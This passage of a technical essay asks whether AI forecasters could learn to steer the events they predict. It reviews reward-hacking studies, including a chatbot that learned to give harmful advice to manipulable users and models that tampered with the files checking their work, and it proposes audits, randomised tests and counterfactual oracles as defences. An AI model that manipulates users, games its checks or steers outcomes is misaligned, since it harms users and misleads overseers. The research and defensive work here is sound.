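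Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Before training, it had given almost no harmful advice in this setting.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many rewarded samples this took. In each iteration, the current model held a new batch of conversations, and Williams and colleagues trained on the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Most runs used 160 conversations per topic in each iteration. With 12 therapy topics, that makes 1,920 conversations per iteration, about 38 of them with gameable users. Each topic had 3,200 starting situations and no run reused one, so a run could last at most 20 iterations and include about 770 conversations with gameable users.

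About 48 of those conversations became good examples if they reached the top sixteenth only as often as the others, and about 770 if they all reached it. So between about 50 and 770 rewarded samples were probably enough, and perhaps fewer, because Williams and colleagues trained only until the reward levelled off.

In a blog post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the team argues that the number of conversations with gameable users matters more than their share of all conversations, as long as the model can tell which users are gameable. Likewise, for a forecaster that can recognise when its predictions could influence outcomes, the number of such cases matters more than their share.

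Almost any clue was enough for the chatbot to tell users apart. In a version where half the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster than it had with the personality notes. In another version, all users started with the same messages, so the chatbot had to work out their type during the conversation. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. If only 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot had no clues, harmful advice would please that 2% and displease everyone else, so training should discourage it.

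Training can also produce extreme behaviour without rewarding it directly. In one test, before each update, another language model removed the conversations it judged harmful. By the end of training it was removing almost all the therapy conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to give extremely harmful advice. The blog post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from mild replies that users had rated slightly higher. A forecaster rewarded for overshooting by two points might likewise start overshooting by ten.

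Two features of this set-up made the exploit easier to learn than steering would be. First, each rating was an average over the scores the simulated user might have given, which removed much of the noise. A forecaster is instead scored on a single outcome, 0 or 1. Second, each conversation had its own rating, so the result of the chatbot's advice was not shared with other rollouts.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2% result. In related work, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users who can only give feedback on a model's existing answers can make it spread false information with a small amount of feedback. But those users were deliberately pushing the model towards a chosen answer, and people who react to a forecast for their own reasons would probably give a less consistent signal.

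### When the model rarely tries the exploit

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes experiments that varied how often a model used the exploit before training. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus if a story contained a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

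The last three columns of the table show the number of steps each growth law from the policy-gradient section predicts, scaled to match the 18 steps for "midnight".

| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it | 1/s law | 1/√s law | log(1/s) law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
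| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 165 | 58 | 28 |

No single law fits all five words. The logarithmic law works for the two most common words, and the square-root law comes close for "copper". "Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took more than twice as long, as the 1/s law would predict. The times in the table rise faster below 1%, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening there. One would expect a steeper rise if most groups of rollouts contained no example of the rarest words.

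The starting rates of the rare words are very uncertain. All five percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If Prime Intellect did use 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in only one of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.004% to 0.9%. The true order of the three rarest words could therefore differ from the measured order.

Words also differ in how easily they fit into a story. "Copper" can describe a key or the colour of leaves, so the model could add it without changing much else. To use "Tuesday", it had to write a different kind of story, and the frequency of nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked rose or fell by more than five percentage points. This extra change may explain some of the delay for "Tuesday".

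If the log-odds of each word rose at a steady rate, the share of stories containing "copper" rose from 0.31% to 5% after about 50 rewarded stories, and the share containing "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 5% after about 100. By the time each word appeared in about half the stories, the number of rewarded stories had reached roughly 700 for "copper" and 1,300 for "Tuesday", because most rewarded samples come after the exploit has become common. These rough counts suggest that a reliable exploit can become established after tens of rewarded samples.

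Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. That may be true if a run is long enough, but real runs have limited length. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in a coding environment, where they could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. Most models never found the exploit on their own, and only two of the eight that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat.

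Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other models for five passes on 15,599 example solutions from a stronger model. The stronger model had cheated in about 1.2% of them, or roughly 187, and these had passed a filter that checked only whether a solution earned the reward. The trained models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned the exploit within 100 steps, or about 25,600 rollouts (32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem). Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely output, and on 85.0% with random sampling.

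When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training without the cheating examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated, so the examples had led it to cheat in the original run. They had much less effect on some other models. Even with the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated on fewer than 20% of problems.

In a second experiment, three small models trained on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Higher shares generally led to earlier cheating. With 100 cheating examples out of 2,000, Llama-3.2-3B went on to cheat about 80% of the time, whereas it had cheated less than 20% of the time with 187 out of 15,599. For this model, the share of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number. This is consistent with the argument in the blog post, which concerns episodes that the model can tell apart. Khalifa and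 colleagues mixed cheating and honest solutions to the same kind of puzzle, so the share would directly affect how often the model tried the exploit at first.

A forecaster could get a similar head start from examples written by a model that already steers, or from overconfidence learned in earlier training.

The habit also spread to other tasks. After training three models on the puzzles, the researchers tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A model could therefore bring a tendency to exploit rewards into forecasting training even if no forecast had ever influenced the outcome it predicted.

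### Why the starting rate does not settle the timing

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 on programming problems that had a loophole. They studied how the exploit's timing varied across 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. They measured the onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used the exploit.

A model that rarely used the exploit at first could have an earlier onset than one that used it more often. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem also shifted the onset, even for the same starting model.

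More rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier. If a model uses an exploit 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16. Using 64 rollouts therefore reduces the number of samples needed only if the onset takes less than a quarter as many steps.

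Chance also affects when an exploit takes over. To see how well real runs could predict the onset, Deng and colleagues split ten runs of each recipe into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. For another recipe, which used less than half the usual learning rate, the medians were identical. Its runs probably all ended before the exploit took over, in which case Deng and colleagues count the final step as the onset.

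The simulator tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, exploit it or do neither, and it learns from earlier runs how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on others. Its average error was 11.3%, and ten runs with the smaller model were enough to predict the onset of exploitation in the larger one. The same approach might work for forecasting, but it would need reference runs in which some forecasts could influence outcomes.

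The main task also affects how quickly a model picks up an exploit. Prime Intellect tested this with writing exercises that had up to nine requirements, such as sentence length, and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses at step 38 when the visible reward was almost impossible to earn, and at steps 47 and 51 when the model earned all of it from the start. When the model could gradually improve at the exercise, this took 58 or 77 steps. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to the exploit growing faster when the model has little left to learn from the main task.

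Those figures seem to come from single runs, so small differences may be chance. But Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the order of the problems. Starting with easy problems made the onset earlier, possibly because the hard ones were then concentrated late in training, when few honest solutions competed with the exploit. Problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

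A well-calibrated forecaster is in a similar position because its accuracy gradient has weakened. But its rewards are noisier than those in the writing exercises, which had fixed rules.

### How forecast steering differs from these exploits

Some differences make steering harder to learn than these exploits, and others make it easier.

| Feature | Exploits in the experiments | Forecast steering | Samples needed for steering |
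|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a successful strategy | Large | Between 0.0011 and 0.16 in the start-up example | More |
| Reliability | Usually pays every time | Weak levers seldom change the outcome | More |
| Opportunities | Every episode, except with the simulated users | Only episodes with a lever | More |
| Timing of the reward | Before the next update | After a day, or after years | Somewhat more, and a much longer wait |
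| Rewards within a group | Separate for each rollout | Often based on one shared outcome | Many more with a group baseline |
| Distance from ordinary behaviour | Often a new behaviour | Can be a slightly higher forecast | Fewer |

We can compare the gains by dividing each by the noise in the reward. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, a program earned three points for passing either the real tests or the weaker check exposed by the loophole. If the model honestly solves 20% of the problems, honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and a successful exploit earns 2.4 points more than the average honest attempt. The gain therefore equals two standard errors with a single attempt.

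The earlier estimates for steering were nine attempts if stating a probability of 1.0 settles the event, and 6,400 episodes with a lever if the influence slope is 0.1. The second estimate is higher than the 5,760 stories it took for "copper" to go from rare to common.

The rarer levers are, the more rollouts are needed. If the model recognises levers and 1% of episodes have one, even an exploit as easy to learn as "copper" would take about 576,000 rollouts, more than a year of *FutureWorld*'s daily cycle. If the model can't recognise levers, weak steering is much harder to learn. The experiments with simulated users give no reason to think otherwise, because the chatbot in them always had some way to identify gameable users.

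Delay matters mainly because the model learns in stages. The "copper" run used 45 updates, each based on new stories from the latest version of the model. If a developer waited for outcomes before each new round of forecasts, 45 rounds would take 45 days if questions resolved the next day and almost nine years if they took ten weeks. The developer could collect new forecasts while waiting, but the model would then learn from forecasts made by its older versions. Correcting for this usually adds noise, so the model would need more samples.

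Shared outcomes could prevent a predictor from learning to steer at all. When Deng and colleagues sampled 16 programs for one problem, each program passed or failed separately, so a successful exploit stood out against the group baseline. When 16 forecasts share one event, the baseline removes the training push toward steering, and adding more rollouts would not restore it. Deng and colleagues' finding that larger groups make exploits appear earlier therefore applies to steering only if each forecast has its own outcome, or if the predictor can identify its own influence within a rollout.

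Steering is easier to learn than the planted exploits in one way, because the model doesn't have to discover a new behaviour. At a starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, so the model had few chances to learn from it at first. Forecasts that scatter around 0.8, however, are above 0.8 about half the time. If each forecast can influence a separate outcome, the model gets evidence about steering from the first batch, though the evidence is weak.

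The exploit experiments are therefore most informative about strong influence that the model can recognise, such as when its forecast goes to an executive who can easily make it come true. They are much less informative about the small, uncertain influence of a public forecast on an election or a share price.

A direct test could be cheap. Prime Intellect reports that a demonstration with its small model cost $0.64, and a 100-step run covers 12,800 rollouts. At that price, the 640,000 episodes needed for a slope of 0.1 and a recognisable lever in 1% of episodes would cost about $32. The 64 million needed when the model can't recognise levers would cost about $3,200. Forecasts with long written reasoning would cost more. A simulated audience could give each forecast its own outcome and hold the lever rate at exactly the value the researcher chose.

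## How to measure and lower the lever rate in a real pipeline

A simulated audience can show how quickly a model learns to use levers, but not how many levers a developer's own pipeline contains. To find that out, the developer can first read a sample of the questions, which takes little effort, and then run experiments on published forecasts, which take far more data. The developer can also sample the model's forecasts to see how often it would try to steer.

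### Auditing a sample of questions

The auditor draws questions at random from those used in training, because discarding unresolved questions before training changes the mix. For each question, the auditor asks who could still have changed the outcome when the model made its forecast, and whether the forecast reached any of them in time. The answers give estimates of u and r.

The US regulators' criteria described earlier can serve as a first screen. JD Supra reports that CFTC staff also see a higher risk of manipulation when a small group decides the outcome, such as the officials at a sporting event, so the screen can cover a committee that sets interest rates. It would still miss close elections and thinly traded shares.

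An auditor who finds no influenceable questions in a random sample of 300 can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on u, the share of all questions that are influenceable. The probability of finding none is (1 − u)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is about 1%. In general, the upper bound after n questions with no influenceable ones is about 3/n (the rule of three), so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

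The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every influenceable question. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for drug trials that recorded no side effects, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much thoroughness can matter. Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs graded by automated tests. A task counted as hackable if a model found code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct repair.

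Claude Sonnet 4 found such code for 22.4% of the tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% of the same tasks over three runs. Repeating the audit with the same model also turned up more hackable tasks. Each of the three runs found 28 or 29, but together they found 35.

Sonnet 4's rate was 39% of Sonnet 5.5's. If a question auditor also recognised only 39% of the influenceable questions and found none among 300, the upper bound on their share would be 3/(300 × 0.39), or 2.6%. The 39% figure comes from programming, so it only illustrates the size of the correction.

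Auditors can also raise false alarms. Sonnet 4 at first seemed to have hacked 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing code was equivalent to the correct repair. Rajan found this by comparing and running the code. A question auditor can't check a suspected lever that way, and a language model asked how someone could influence an event will nearly always suggest something, so a person should check each suggestion against the one-point cut-off used earlier for live questions.

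### Withholding and varying forecasts at random

A developer can test whether publishing forecasts changes outcomes by making every forecast as usual, flipping a coin to decide whether to publish each one, and comparing outcomes for published and unpublished forecasts. The comparison should be among forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those near 0.8, because the effects could cancel in the overall average if high forecasts raise the chance of an event and low ones reduce it.

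The number of questions depends on the smallest shift the developer wants to find. Wharton (2021) gives 80% as a common benchmark for statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a shift from 80% to 81% takes about 25,000 questions per group. A five-point shift takes about 900 and a ten-point shift about 200. At 322 resolved questions a day, *FutureWorld* would need five months to supply the 50,000 questions for both groups in the one-point case, even if every forecast were near 0.8.

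Withholding forecasts measures the effect of publishing the model's usual forecast, but whether the model has a lever depends on what a different forecast would have done. Readers who already expected 0.8 might ignore a forecast of 0.8 but act on 0.95. An executive might also respond to a question's existence, whatever the forecast, as seems to have happened on Coinbase's earnings call.

To measure the influence slope itself, the developer can publish a number 0.05 above or below the model's forecast, again chosen by coin flip. If every question has a lever with a slope of 0.1, average outcomes in the two groups will differ by one percentage point, and detecting that difference again takes about 25,000 questions per group. If only 10% of questions have such a lever, the average difference is a tenth of a percentage point, and the test takes 2.5 million questions per group.

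Changing an honest forecast by 0.05 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but customers should know that the published numbers include noise. The developer should also keep these outcomes out of training, because random variation in forecasts lets a value-based learner discover influence in stored records.

#### Results from intervention testing

Gower-Winter and Krempl, whose coin-flip test assigns yes-or-no predictions at random, compare the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. They derive the number of cases needed per group as

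N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the chances of the event after each prediction and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For 80% against 81%, the formula gives about 12,060, roughly half the earlier figure. At that size the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time.

In their simulations, strong effects showed up with as few as ten cases per group, but 10,000 were too few when a and b were nearly equal. They call the combinations of a and b that a given number of cases can't separate "regions of indistinguishability". With 10,000 cases per group and a base rate of 80%, that region covers shifts of up to about one percentage point.

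They also applied the test to records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the full data for men's clothing (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect for women's (p = 0.87). The test found the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data. The effect was tiny and clicks were rare. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so the case mainly shows how much data the test needs to detect a weak effect.

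#### Effects that averages conceal

Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect all cases similarly. Where this assumption is false, a positive result still shows influence, but a negative result can't rule it out.

Suppose an experiment publishes 25,000 forecasts and withholds another 25,000, all for events with a 0.8 chance of happening. For 1% of the questions in each group, the reader can make the event happen and will do so if they see the forecast, which raises the chance to 1.0. Averaged over all questions, publishing shifts the outcome rate by only 0.2 points, and the experiment has about a 9% chance of detecting that. But among the 250 questions in each group that the reader can settle, the difference is 20 points, or nearly eight standard errors. A model that can recognise those questions, perhaps because the prompt names the reader, could easily learn from them, while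 an auditor who tests only the overall average would probably miss the effect.

Detecting such differences takes much more data than detecting an average effect. With two equal subgroups, the estimated difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times the sample, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. Here that would be 400,000 questions per group.

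A large effect in a small, known subgroup is much easier to find. The auditor can use the question audit to choose a few subgroups, such as questions about the reader's own decisions, before looking at the results. Choosing in advance matters because testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average if forecasts have no effect.

### Estimating how often the model tries to steer

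The experiments measure influence, but the number of rewarded steering samples also depends on s, the probability that the model gives a steering forecast when it has a lever. When steering forecasts are simply overconfident, the developer can estimate s by sampling, for example, 64 forecasts for each of 300 questions and counting those at least 15 points more extreme than the question's average. Finding none among the 19,200 would put the upper bound on s near 0.016% if the samples were independent, but the true bound would be higher because forecasts on the same question tend to resemble one another. The developer could also run each question with and without a named reader in the prompt to see whether the model changes its forecasts for an audience.

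Steering that depends on deliberate reasoning about readers may be too rare to appear in such a sample. Importance sampling estimates rare behaviour by drawing from a second source that produces it often, then correcting for the difference. Suppose the second source opens its reasoning a certain way 10% of the time and the model under test does so 0.01% of the time. Each steering forecast that follows this opening counts as a thousandth of a case.

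EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this approach on a language model that was learning to exploit flawed tests in coding problems. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits without written reasoning. They had the copy write its own reasoning, then gave the first few words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. They compared the resulting estimates with exploit rates counted directly from up to 64 attempts per problem.

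| Saved version of the model | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimates for the first three versions were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Over ten million attempts, the first estimate implies 0.03 exploits, while the counted rate implies 2,900. The counted rate is rough, since it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. A few samples with very large weights can dominate the average, and this instability also produced the impossible 140%.

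Most early exploits seem to have been accidental. Of the 56 the researchers examined from version 15, 62.5% came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The openings borrowed from the copy led the model towards deliberate exploits, so the method missed the more common kind. A forecaster's first steering forecasts might likewise come from ordinary overconfidence, and counting them directly would catch cases that a search for reasoning about readers would miss.

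The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using only the change in the estimates over the first few saved versions, EleutherAI ranked all six kinds of exploit that later exceeded a 10% rate above the ten that didn't. That test was easy, because eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated or differently harmful data. The researchers also used supervised training, so nobody yet knows whether the trend would give the same warning during reinforcement learning. For a forecaster, a rising estimate would be a reason to investigate, but a low one would not justify using a very small s in the calculation.

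### Training only on forecasts nobody saw

A developer can lower the lever rate by keeping forecasts private until the event resolves, or by dropping influenceable questions from training. Neither works for a product whose customers want forecasts about their own decisions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle for such cases.

For a small random share of questions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated program waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. For all other questions, people see the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero. The reward is

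R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for the answer o given the outcome F. The oracle's answer can affect its reward only when nobody reads it, so the lever rate among the scored episodes is zero, even if all the questions are influenceable. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual world has no path to the reward.

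The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* stresses that the system should choose the training episodes after the model has answered, in a way the model can't predict. Otherwise the model could behave differently when it expects people to read its answer.

The zero reward also causes a problem with the Brier score, because zero is the score of a perfect forecast. With a fixed baseline, every published forecast would be rewarded as if it were perfect, which adds a lot of noise. One participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* suggests skipping the update for published answers, which avoids this.

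#### Fewer training labels

If the system hides 1% of forecasts, 100,000 forecasts supply only 1,000 training outcomes, and 1,000 people go without an answer. Medicine has a close counterpart in the holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors get no risk score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates how large this group should be. A new score trained on a small group is inaccurate, but a larger group leaves more patients without the benefit of the current score.

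Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate the best holdout set contains about 10,271 of them, or 2.6%. They had to use synthetic data for part of this calculation, and a second method gave 13,313. Under common conditions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a service with four times as many users needs to withhold only twice as many forecasts.

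Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set. A forecasting developer likewise can't just train on the published forecasts that customers seem to have ignored, because whether customers act may depend on the forecast.

#### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people then read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of company profits, described earlier, the oracle's error fell to zero in hidden episodes but not in published ones. Actual profit in published episodes is 30% higher than a perfect forecast of the unread profit, so the average squared error settles at about 19. Customers who checked the oracle's record would find its forecasts consistently too low.

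For warnings, however, it is usually more useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score that takes its own effect into account might settle at 30%, which would lead doctors to treat the patient less than a 50% risk warrants.

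*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's internal model of the world. Real customers would still receive every forecast, but the forecasts would be only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them.

#### Leaks between predictors

Hiding one forecast doesn't help much if people can get a similar one elsewhere, as in the earlier case of reworded questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. Doctors could create a similar leak by learning how a risk score behaves and applying that knowledge to patients in the holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning different doctors to the holdout patients.

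Two companies could cause the same problem without meaning to. If each hides a random 1% of its forecasts and trains on those, the other company's forecast is still public in 99% of those episodes. Neither model has a lever on its own training outcomes, but each learns to predict a world that the other has influenced. In the earlier bank-run example, two models that started just above 60% could push each other up to 90%. A comment on the post about random selection proposes that developers share one random draw, so that they all hide their forecasts on the same questions. Within one company this is easy, as long as the system recognises reworded versions of a question.

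### A worked audit

A hypothetical company sells forecasts to businesses and retrains its model on 200,000 resolved questions a year. Each customer gets one forecast with its own outcome. The company uses a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned critic, so no group baseline cancels the steering push. For simplicity, every event has a 0.8 chance of happening.

The auditor reads 300 random questions and finds 36 whose outcomes someone could have influenced. In 18 of those cases, the forecast reached such a person in time. The estimates are therefore 12% for u and 50% for r, which gives a lever rate of 6% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 9%). The customers in those 18 cases had all written in their requests that the question was about their own decision, and no other customer in the sample had.

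The company then adds or subtracts five points at random on 50,000 forecasts. Across all of them, outcomes in the two groups don't differ detectably. Among the 3,000 forecasts about customers' own decisions, the event happens two points more often after the higher forecasts, a slope of 0.2. The confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49, so the experiment hasn't established an effect, but slopes above 0.5 are unlikely.

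Finally, the company samples 64 forecasts for each of the 18 questions with a lever. Of these 1,152 forecasts, 23 overshoot the question's average by 15 points or more, so s is about 2%. With a slope of 0.2, a 15-point overshoot changes the outcome 3% of the time.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever rate, f | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Forecasts with a lever, of 200,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
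| Chance that the model tries to steer, s | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Influence slope, β | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt works, w | 0.3% | 3% | 7.5% |
| **Expected rewarded steering samples a year** | **0.1** | **7** | **68** |

The low slope is the smallest in the earlier table of measured effects, because the experiment can't exclude zero. The range for s is a judgement, because there are only 18 questions and forecasts on the same question are similar. The low and high columns assume every factor is at its extreme at once, which is unlikely.

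The middle estimate of seven counts only overshoots of 15 points or more, but smaller ones also train the model. If 2% of forecasts overshoot by at least that much and the scatter is normal, its standard deviation is about 7 points. Counting every forecast above 0.8 then gives about 70 rewarded samples a year. By the earlier formula, a model that recognises levers, as the customers' requests allow here, would need about 3,000 forecasts with a lever for the steering signal to reach two standard errors. This company supplies that many in three months. A model that couldn't recognise levers would need over 800,000 forecasts in total, about four years' worth.

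The remedy that loses the least training data is to stop training on questions about customers' own decisions, which account for 6% of the labels. The auditor found no levers among the other 282 questions in the sample, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on their lever rate. At the middle values of s and w, the remaining 188,000 forecasts would yield at most about 1.2 rewarded steering samples a year, or about three if the auditor recognised only 39% of the levers.

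A counterfactual oracle that hid 5% of all forecasts would bring the lever rate to zero, but the company would have only 10,000 labels to train on, and 10,000 customers would get no answer. The company could instead hide forecasts only on questions about customers' own decisions. Hiding a fifth of those would supply 2,400 labels a year without levers, and the company could keep training on all its other questions.
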